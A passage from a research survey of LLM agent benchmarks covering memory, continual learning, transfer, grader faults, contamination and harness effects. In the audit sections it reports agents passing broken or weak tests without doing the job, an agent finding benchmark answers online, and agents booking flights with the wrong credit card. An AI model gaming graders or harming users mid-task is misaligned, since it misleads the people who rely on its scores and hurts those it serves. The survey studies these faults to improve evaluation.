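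Part of the overall gain may also come from learning answer formats. GPT-5.3-Codex's exact-match score in healthcare rose from 0.321 to 0.857, with or without a library. A jump that large is easier to explain if the model learned how to word its answers, in addition to any medicine it learned from the feedback.

A larger skill library wasn't necessarily more useful. GPT-4o created more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, apparently because many were too specific to one task.

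*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared "composed" task streams, built so that later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows, with "naive" streams that don't guarantee such reuse. Differences between memory systems were much clearer on the composed streams. On the naive streams, and on tasks held out from the stream, gains were often small and memory sometimes made agents perform worse.

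Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page of compiled results, lists programming scores. On the composed stream, Shu and colleagues' MemProbe scored 66.7%, another memory system scored 62.5%, and an agent without memory scored 44.8%. On the naive stream, AWM scored 44.5%, almost the same as the 44.8% without memory. This supports Asawa and colleagues' argument that a flat score on unrelated tasks is weak evidence of whether an agent can learn. But the composed streams guarantee that something earlier is useful, so their gains are probably larger than an agent would get in ordinary work.

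*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to embodied agents, which act through a robot or simulated body. The agent completes two related basic tasks before each of 100 advanced ones. Testers can compare its success on the advanced tasks with that of an agent that skips the basic ones.

### Carrying experience into another environment

Most of these experiments test transfer within one kind of work. LifeMem is the main exception, because its task stream covers household simulators, tool calling, web search, databases and websites. Its memory comes from recorded runs, some of which the researchers generated with GPT-4.1, so the agents learn from examples more than from their own attempts.

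Learning later environments doesn't always lower an agent's scores on earlier ones. With GPT-4o-mini and LifeMem, final scores on earlier environments were on average 5.7% higher than when the agent had just learned them, while with AutoSkill they were 8.5% lower. AutoSkill had the lowest overall score of the four memory systems with all three models, although it had led on PATH-Bench's programming tasks. Qiu and colleagues attribute its low score to irrelevant skills from other environments crowding its prompts. However, this stream places similar environments next to each other, so a gain on ALFWorld could come from ScienceWorld, another text world, rather than from very different kinds of tasks.

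Most of LifeMem's benefit came from using examples from the same environment. GPT-4o-mini averaged 28.8% without memory, 42.8% with these examples and 44.1% when it also had the general skills. The skills are the only part that can carry knowledge between environments, and adding them raised the three models' averages by 0.9 to 2.6 points.

Two further tests used tasks that were absent from the stream:

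| Test | Model | No memory | LifeMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims on Wikipedia (100 tasks) | GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 49% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 46% |
| τ-bench airline (50 tasks) | GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 38% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 44% |

In the first, the task was new, but the agent had already used the same Wikipedia tools to answer HotpotQA questions. In the second, the agent had experience of τ-bench's retail tasks. (One table in the paper labels the training environment as airline, but its count of 115 test tasks matches the retail part.) The airline tasks have different tools and rules, but the agent is still a customer service assistant changing a database.

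The airline gains amount to three tasks out of 50 for each model, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini solved three fewer tasks with each of two other memory systems than with no memory. It did equally well on the airline tasks with only the general skills, so it didn't need the detailed recordings. The published comparison has no run that leaves out only the retail experience, so the improvement could come from general advice about using tools.

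Older evidence is even narrower, as *CLIN* reported gains of 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks, all within ScienceWorld. The evidence that LLM agents can use experience from one environment in a substantially different one is therefore mainly a few small gains, and researchers have not traced any of them to a particular earlier environment.

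## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

A gain of three tasks out of 50, like LifeMem's on the τ-bench airline tasks, is even weaker evidence of improvement if the grader is wrong about some of those tasks. Several groups have checked how often graders are wrong and whether models had already seen the answers. Some of the faults they found raise scores and others lower them, sometimes within the same benchmark.

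### Faulty tasks and graders

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist for agent benchmarks to ten popular ones. Seven had some tasks that didn't properly test the intended skill, and seven had graders that could misjudge the result. All ten left out information that readers need to interpret the scores.

One of the largest faults was in τ-bench, where an agent that does nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In these tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. On the airline tasks, the agent that does nothing would outscore an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

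This mostly inflates the scores of weak agents, because a capable agent that reads the policy and refuses the request deserves to pass. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that τ²-bench addresses several of τ-bench's known faults. Sierra corrected more of the older tasks when it released τ³-bench.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated the effect of faults in four other benchmarks:

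| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | the grader accepts some wrong answers | raises them by 1.4–5.2% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | the tests miss some errors | raises them by about 31 points |
| SWE-Lancer | an agent can satisfy the grader without doing the job | could raise them to 100% |
| OSWorld, web browser tasks | changes to real websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | lowered one agent's score by 28 points |

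The OSWorld figure is probably the most that the fault could lower an agent's score, since 13 is 28% of 46. Revised versions of both WebArena and OSWorld have since appeared. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark then in development, and removed faults that had inflated scores by 33 points.

Reviewers can miss such faults because a task's instruction, reference solution and grader may each look fine alone. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which has a language model read all three together and list contradictions for an expert to check. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects, and the benchmark's developers confirmed them all. Nine subject experts had helped review the tasks before release. In one task, the instruction specifies drugs in SMILES, a chemical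 notation, but the grader checks for their ordinary names, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Correcting the benchmark raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

The same audit discovered those 12 defects, so they don't show how many others BenchGuard missed. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better estimate. Experts had separately rechecked 50 of its tasks and revised 17, fixing 24 problems. Five language models together found 20 of the 24 (83%), and the best single model found 13. Phylo, a company where some of the BenchGuard researchers work, published the expert revisions, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

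The BIXBench audit cost less than $15, but 272 of its findings didn't match any expert revision. The researchers reviewed these in under an hour. Most were minor or debatable, but some pointed to likely faults that the experts had missed in five tasks. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples from the data, which the instruction doesn't mention.

Software benchmarks have had especially thorough audits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.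 One task's tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so they can reject a correct fix that doesn't use it.

Faults of this sort lower scores. They affect about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks are sound. Epoch AI estimated a lower error rate of 5–10%, partly because project maintainers had accepted the original fixes. But developers write tests to check their own fixes, and those tests can be too specific to them.

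OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

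Many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro lower scores, but some raise them. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. If all 200 tasks from the first review were impossible, no model could score above 73%. The best score had reached 80.3%, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks.

LoCoMo also has faults that can lower or raise a system's score. penfieldlabs found 99 errors, including invented facts, in the answer key for 1,540 questions, so a system can lose marks for correct answers. The model that grades the answers also accepted up to 63% of answers that penfieldlabs had deliberately made wrong. At that rate, a system that got 70% of the questions right could score 89%, though a system's real mistakes may be easier to catch than the deliberate ones.

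Zep, which sells a memory system, lists other problems with LoCoMo. Some questions attribute an action to the wrong speaker, and one asks when someone went camping even though that person went twice.

### Answers that models have already seen

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was contamination, meaning that a model saw the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1, which was correct.

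OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task from only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. Contamination also makes the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the original fix can use the function name the tests require, while one that writes its own correct fix may fail. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

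Answers can also leak through the harness or the web. Kapoor and colleagues found that one of τ-bench's official agents had real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. They had already spent about $1,000 testing the agent, and they discarded the results. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they identified eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Both kinds of leak inflate scores, and the team noticed them only because it used a language model to search the agents' logs.

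### Passing work of poor quality

An agent can pass a sound test even if it worked badly along the way, and Oh and colleagues found in a small survey that few agent benchmarks grade individual turns. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that an agent usually scores zero whether it declines to answer or does real damage, and they saw agents book flights with the wrong credit card.

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each run, they merged other successful runs at the same task into a map of routes that work. They scored the run on how much of the map it covered and how sensibly it moved between exploring, editing and testing. They rated 20.2% of the runs as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as "lucky passes". The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

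The 122 lucky passes were of several types:

| Type | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 |
| Short fix that the agent never tested | 19 |
| Valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Far too much exploring | 5 |

The valid but unusual solutions are hardly lucky. Only the incomplete fixes, 3.6% of the successful runs, clearly inflate the benchmark's score. A program sorted the runs into these types, so the counts are approximate. An agent's reliance on trial and error still matters where tests are expensive or mistakes are hard to undo.

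Project maintainers reject many more passing fixes. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 fixes written by five models, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

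Even after this adjustment, the models' fixes scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Some fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The automated score therefore overstates how many fixes a project could use as they are.

METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

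The maintainers also checked fixes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one task. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in many tasks. Both findings may be right, because an overly strict test doesn't change the result when the agent's fix is wrong anyway, and 27 tasks are a small sample.

### The same model in a different harness

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare models under the same conditions. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a harness made for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench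 Verified.

In December 2025, the leaderboard's team reported a much larger effect in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had run four models on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, the team's specialised harness.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
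| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 scored 33% with the general-purpose harness, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a page on the leaderboard's website. Its score therefore ranged from 33% to 78% depending on the harness. Changing the harness also reversed the ranking of the two Opus models.

Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so its standard error is about seven points. Opus 4.1's nine-point drop could be chance, but Opus 4.5's 36-point rise is far too large for that. The comparison is less exact for the two Sonnet models, because their CORE-Agent scores match runs in the official results, *CORE-Bench Hard*, that used a high reasoning setting, and the Claude Code entries don't list that setting.

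The team isn't sure why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with its own harness, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back stronger models. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and found that adding to the harness did not consistently make agents more reliable.

Carlini also noticed grading errors. The team checked the answers by hand and found that the grader had marked Opus 4.5 wrong on eight tasks it had solved. They removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%, compared with 42% under the original harness and grading.

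The grading errors in CORE-Bench were much less apparent when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. Stronger agents solved some tasks by correct methods that the designers hadn't expected, and the grader rejected those solutions. The team has now declared the benchmark solved and plans to test agents on a second set of papers it had kept private.

Some changes to the test conditions are harder for testers to notice. The model host Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the switch aren't comparable. If an agent reaches a provider's usage limit and stops without reporting an error, the grader counts that as a wrong answer. On three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents ran into obstacles such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't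 tell how many of those tasks the agents would otherwise have solved.

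## Where the designs agree, where they conflict and what none of them measures

Faulty graders and different harnesses make scores risky to compare across benchmarks. Comparing what the benchmarks require of an agent is safer, and several research groups have published tables that do this.

### Published comparisons and their errors

He et al. compare MemoryArena with nine other benchmarks on five features: comparison of different kinds of memory, agent actions, environment feedback, tasks that span several sessions, and subtasks that depend on one another. Only MemoryArena has all five. LoCoMo and LongMemEval have memory comparison and multiple sessions, while WebArena and WebShop have actions and feedback. Evo-Memory lacks only dependent subtasks, and AgencyBench lacks only memory comparison.

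A benchmark can have a feature in the table without requiring agents to rely on it. LoCoMo, for example, gets a tick for multiple sessions, but its conversations fit in a context window, so a model can answer without persistent memory. The table has no column for transfer.

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 benchmarks that test memory for conversations and 31 that test agents at work. It tags only two of the 31, Evo-Memory and LifelongAgentBench, as tests of learning from experience during use. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmarks by whether they test memory for facts or for experience.

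Some entries in these tables conflict with the original papers:

| Benchmark | Entry in the comparison | Original paper |
|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench | 138 tasks with 4.31 subtasks each (He and colleagues) | 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, so 4.31 tasks per scenario |
| WebShop | 200 tasks (He and colleagues) | 12,087 instructions |
| MemoryAgentBench | 207 questions (Huang and colleagues) | 2,071 questions |
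| τ²-bench | 2,300 tasks (Huang and colleagues) | 2,285 generated telecom tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114 |
| LoCoMo | a real environment (Hu and colleagues) | conversations that language models wrote and people edited |

The WebShop figure may refer to a test subset, and the MemoryAgentBench figure has probably lost a digit.

### Fifteen benchmarks compared

The next table uses "allowed", "required" and "isolated" as defined at the start of the report. Here, a property is "required" if at least half of the tasks need it. The entries describe each benchmark's standard set-up, so memory is marked "absent" for WebArena even though researchers can add it.

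| Benchmark | Tasks | Size | Typical length | Grader | Long trajectories | Tool use | Memory | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | web and file questions | 466 | 5 to 10 steps for a person | reference answer | allowed | required, isolated | absent | absent |
| BrowseComp-Plus | search in fixed documents | 830 | 22 searches (GPT-5) | reference answer | allowed | required | absent | absent |
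| WebArena | websites | 812 | 13 steps | final state or answer | allowed | required | absent | absent |
| OSWorld 2.0 | desktop work | 108 | 191 steps (Claude Opus 4.8) | final state | required | required | absent | absent |
| ARC-AGI-3 | games without instructions | 135 | at least six levels | levels and actions | required | absent | absent | allowed |
| τ²-bench | customer service | 278 | 1 to 12 actions (telecom) | final state | absent | required | absent | absent |
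| SWE-bench Verified | bug fixes | 500 | under an hour for a person | software tests | allowed | allowed | absent | absent |
| Vending-Bench | simulated business | 1 | up to 2,000 messages | cash and stock | required | required | allowed | absent |
| EdgeBench | science, software, games | 134 | 12 hours or more | hidden tests | isolated | required | absent | absent |
| LongMemEval-S | questions about past chats | 500 | 115,000 tokens to read | model with reference answer | absent | absent | allowed | absent |
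| MERIT | support and assistance | generated | 4 to 6 sessions | final state | absent | required | required, isolated | absent |
| MemoryArena | shopping, travel, search, proofs | 701 | 57 steps | purchases, plans or answers | required | required | required | allowed |
| Continual Learning Bench | six task streams | 301 | 12 to 120 tasks per stream | varies by stream | allowed | allowed | isolated | isolated |
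| Continual AutoResearch | predictive models | 32 with a predecessor | 30 minutes | hidden data | allowed | required | isolated | isolated |
| PATH-Bench | code and tool calls | 240 | over 100 tasks per sequence | tests or expected calls | absent | required | isolated | isolated |

Eleven of the fifteen benchmarks require tool use, four require long trajectories, two require persistent memory and none requires transfer between tasks. Four require at least two of these properties. OSWorld 2.0 and Vending-Bench require long trajectories and tool use, MERIT requires tool use and persistent memory, and MemoryArena requires all three.

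MemoryArena's entries somewhat overstate what it measures. Its 57 steps are spread over about seven sessions, or roughly eight per session. The 221 web-search tasks, almost a third of the total, may not need memory, because the last session repeats the whole question.

To require transfer, a benchmark would have to limit exploration so tightly that only an agent that already knew the rule could succeed, because a capable agent with time to explore can usually work out the rule again. The three benchmarks that isolate transfer avoid this problem by measuring how much experience helps. However, keeping or wiping all of an agent's experience changes memory and transfer at the same time.

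No benchmark in the table requires or isolates both long trajectories and transfer, so none covers all four properties. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to combining the two, since its later levels reward the use of rules learned on earlier ones.

*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) fills part of this gap. It tests agents in KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards, and in the game Minecraft, where they have up to 12,000 steps to find a diamond and 36,000 to defeat a dragon. Agents can carry memory from one task to the next, and the paper also tests agents without persistent memory for comparison. But memory also helps within a 36,000-step task, so a higher score with persistent memory would not establish transfer between tasks.

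That study has only three runs per configuration because long runs with the best models are expensive. Cost probably also explains the gap in the table. A stream of ten 12-hour tasks, run five times with experience and five times without, would take 1,200 hours of agent time for one model. Each run with experience would last five days, because its tasks have to run in order.

### High recall scores and poor use of memory

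Memory systems that correctly answer over 90% of the questions in LoCoMo complete few of the tasks in MemoryArena. Part of the drop comes from scoring whole chains of subtasks. But a system with 93% accuracy on each of seven independent subtasks would still complete all seven about 60% of the time, and most of the measured scores are below 30%.

Task difficulty explains more. MemoryArena's travel tasks extend TravelPlanner, an older benchmark that needs no memory between sessions, yet GPT-4 completed only 0.6% of TravelPlanner's plans, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. MERIT's tasks are easy, and agents with a suitable memory often acted correctly on everything they had to remember.

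He and colleagues suggest two further causes. Memory systems return shortened or reordered text, which may suit a model less well than the original record. Nobody trained the agent and the memory system together, so the agent may search badly or misuse what it finds. Their results allow a rough test of these explanations, because the search methods also lacked joint training but mostly return original text.

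| What GPT-5-mini used | Purchases correct | Travel requests satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58% | 52% |
| Four search methods | 52–56% | 45–51% |
| Five memory systems | 27–50% | 0–36% |

The search methods did nearly as well as the full history, so lost detail is a better explanation than the lack of joint training, at least for these tasks. *AdMem* (2026) similarly argues that systems such as Mem0 and MemGPT mainly suit questions about fixed records, not work with tools. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one search method, GraphRAG, also reorganises the text and still did well.

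A question about the past makes it obvious that an agent should look something up, but an agent at work has to realise this by itself. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) adds a second model as a memory agent and leaves the acting agent unchanged, which is a good way to test whether better-timed reminders help. But its tests use Terminal-Bench 2.0 and τ²-bench, whose tasks each last one session, so they don't cover memory between sessions.

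Recall scores also provide little evidence about which memories are worth keeping. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) divides records from LongMemEval-V2 into 1,889 page visits and estimates which visits are relevant to which later questions. Its screening rules allow at most eight visits per question, and under those rules only 35 visits are relevant to more than one question. A system could therefore do well on this benchmark without learning to recognise knowledge it will need repeatedly.

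### Full context is faster in one study and more expensive in another

In MemoryArena, GPT-5-mini was faster on average with its full history than with any memory system, and usually at least as accurate. In MERIT, replaying the full history was the most accurate option on facts that had changed, but it added four times as much cost as a fact store. These results are compatible because MemoryArena's figures are in seconds and MERIT's are in dollars. Memory systems make extra model calls to store and fetch information, which takes time. The model reads a full history quickly, but the developer pays for that text again in every session.

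The difference in speed also depends on the task. In tests by He and colleagues, a shopping subtask took 83 seconds with a memory system called Mirix and 95 seconds with the full history, while web search took 229 seconds with Mem0 and 60 seconds with the full history. Their figures therefore include exceptions to their statement that agents with external memory always had the highest latency.

Giving an agent its full history becomes harder to justify as the history grows. If every session adds 10,000 tokens and the agent rereads all earlier sessions at the start of each new one, it rereads 450,000 tokens over ten sessions and 49.5 million over 100. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but it still grows faster than the number of sessions. Accuracy can also fall, as it did in MemoryArena's long web-search tasks. Good results with the full history on short tests are therefore weak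 evidence about how well it would work for an agent that does a thousand related tasks.

### Faster work without better final results

Experience gave agents in Continual AutoResearch a lead of 24 points a quarter of the way through a task, but only 1.2 points at the deadline. In Continual Learning Bench, the best agents achieved 20–25% of the possible improvement. The scoring explains part of this difference. The database stream in Continual Learning Bench rewards agents for using fewer queries, so working faster raises their score even if their answers stay the same. Continual AutoResearch would also have shown large gains if its deadline had been 7.5 minutes.

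Where the agent can find the information it needs probably matters too. In Continual AutoResearch, a fresh agent can find most of what it needs in each dataset, so it can catch up by running more experiments. In the sales stream of Continual Learning Bench, an agent learns about growth and prices over several years of forecasts, and extra time on one forecast may not replace that experience. Claude Code's large gain there fits this explanation, although Claude Code also reused models it had already trained.

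Experience could also hurt final results by making an agent settle on a familiar approach too soon, as on one of the energy tasks, but the evidence that this happens in general is weak.

### Gaps that surveys found and newer tests have partly filled

Oh and colleagues reviewed 44 agent benchmarks released between February 2023 and February 2026. Thirty grade only the whole run, ten grade milestones, and four grade every turn. Three of those four, API-Bank, Clembench and Mind2Web, date from 2023, so grading every turn isn't a recent trend.

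Labelling each step takes a lot of work, because runs can exceed a hundred steps and a person may need a couple of hours just to understand a task's rules. Several actions may also be reasonable at the same point. Mind2Web instead compares each action with a recorded one, which can penalise a valid alternative.

Newer benchmarks give more detail about results than about actions. OSWorld 2.0 averages 27 checkpoints per task, and Continual Learning Exam has checklists of about the same length. These show how much of the work an agent got right, but often don't identify which action caused a failure. *AgentLens* comes closer to identifying it by comparing a run with other successful routes. That method needs many successful runs, so it is least useful on the hardest tasks.

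Yehudai and colleagues also found that benchmarks gave too little attention to cost, safety and the difference between a model and its harness. Coverage of cost has improved most, and OSWorld 2.0, MERIT and Continual Learning Bench all include it in their results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and MerchantBench test models in more than one harness, although most published scores still come from a single combination of model and harness.

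Safety is still mostly tested separately from capability. Of eight benchmarks that Yehudai and colleagues compare, only τ-bench explicitly includes safety constraints. On ToolEmu, a safety benchmark from 2023, even the safest agent had failures with potentially severe consequences in 23.9% of cases. An ordinary capability benchmark could give an agent full marks despite such a failure if the final result was correct.

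Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and sorted the reported problems into six groups: tool calls, planning, long runs, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of the tests. Only two of the papers focus mainly on coordination, and only two on safety.

Their most useful finding is that agents that can do the parts of a task often fail at the whole. On TravelPlanner, for example, a stronger reasoning model completed about 10% of the plans, and the best combination of a model with outside checking programs completed about 65%, so much of the difficulty was in checking all the constraints together. Some of the review's other figures are out of date, including success rates below 10% on tasks that take people more than four hours.

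Huang and colleagues found few memory tests that cover compression, forgetting, or admitting that information is missing. *MEMGYM* now tests how well a memory module condenses a long run, and the database stream in Continual Learning Bench makes some old knowledge wrong. MemBench measures accuracy within a fixed memory budget, but it uses questions. None of the action-based tests described here limits memory storage so that an agent has to decide what to delete.

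### Transfer between unlike environments

*LifeMem* includes one of the closest tests of this ability, since its agents use experience from households, databases and websites. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), an agent can search past trajectories from its own and other environments, and each task keeps its original grader. The study measures both whether the new attempt succeeds and how much work it takes, so it can detect transfer that saves work without improving the result.

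Very different environments share few commands or facts, so experience in one is likely to give at most a small benefit in another. Any benefit may also come from general habits, such as checking a tool's output, that an agent could learn anywhere. If experience raised success from 40% to 44%, testers would need about 2,400 independent tasks with the experience and another 2,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both would reduce that number, but 50 tasks would still be far too few.

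Identifying which earlier environment produced the benefit takes more runs, because each ordered pair of environments needs a comparison with and without the earlier experience. Ten environments form 90 such pairs.

### Learning through weight updates

In the task streams described earlier, agents store experience as text, code or files, and the model's weights stay the same. An agent could also learn by training on its experience, so that it wouldn't have to search a store for every task. Hu and colleagues list the main drawbacks: training can damage older abilities, updates take a lot of compute, and it is hard to change or remove one piece of knowledge without side effects.

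The tests that come closest to measuring repeated model updates during months of work train small models in ALFWorld or WebShop and then try them on new tasks in the same simulator, so they measure only learning before deployment. Other researchers have tested methods for editing thousands of facts in a model at once, but an edited fact is much simpler than a skill learned from experience.

A fair test would have to check many unrelated abilities after each update, because an update could damage any of them. It would also need several copies of the model, trained on the same tasks in different orders, to separate the effect of the tasks from that of their order. Outside researchers usually can't do this with the best commercial models because they don't have the weights.

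### Memory over months of real use

LongMemEval-V2 supplies up to 115 million tokens of past trajectories, as much material as months of work might produce. But the system receives the finished record, so what it stores can't affect later events in that record. *Momento* (2026) comes closer to such work in another respect, because its agents use tools in environments that persist over several sessions, and earlier sessions affect what they should do. Many of their tool calls failed, most often lookups of a customer's membership status or benefits, so a poor result isn't necessarily a memory failure.

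A real six-month test would be hard to repeat. Users would change their habits in response to the agent, and researchers would have no identical set of users on which to test an agent without memory for comparison. The developer might replace the model halfway through. The records would contain private information, so other researchers might not be able to check them. Simulated months avoid these problems but leave out most of the ways people, software and rules change.

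### Knowledge shared among users or agents

The group travel tasks in MemoryArena are a limited test of how an agent handles knowledge from several users. The agent can see every traveller's plan, so it never has to decide who may know what.

A shared memory in the bookshop would raise that problem. If an agent learns from Mara's order that staff must release locked orders, it should make that rule available to every other agent, but it should not give Mara's office address to another customer. A test would therefore have to check that agents share useful knowledge without revealing private information.

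Some benchmarks test teams of agents, but usually on a single task. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, point out that one agent's invented fact or wrong tool call can spread through a team, which hides the original cause. If the agents share a persistent memory, such an error could also affect later tasks by agents that didn't make it. To measure this effect, testers would have to record which agent wrote each memory entry and which agents used it, then repeat the runs without the faulty entry.

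### Judgment without quick feedback

METR's tasks on designing AI evaluations and judging philosophical arguments test this ability most directly, but there are very few of them. MerchantBench tests a milder form of it through delayed refunds and reviews. Its agents eventually get a clear financial result, whereas a researcher may not know for years whether they chose a good direction.

Experts can grade such work sooner, but they are expensive and may disagree. Preparing good tasks takes time even for narrower work. MemoryArena (He et al.) reports that senior PhD-level experts spent eight to ten hours on each of its mathematics and physics tasks, which have answers a grader can check.

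Old decisions with known outcomes would be an easier source of tasks. A tester could give an agent the evidence available to a research group ten years ago and have it choose what to study, but the model's training data may include the outcome. Using recent or unpublished decisions would reduce that risk, but fewer of them have known outcomes. A good decision can also turn out badly by chance, so testers would need many cases to distinguish judgment from luck.
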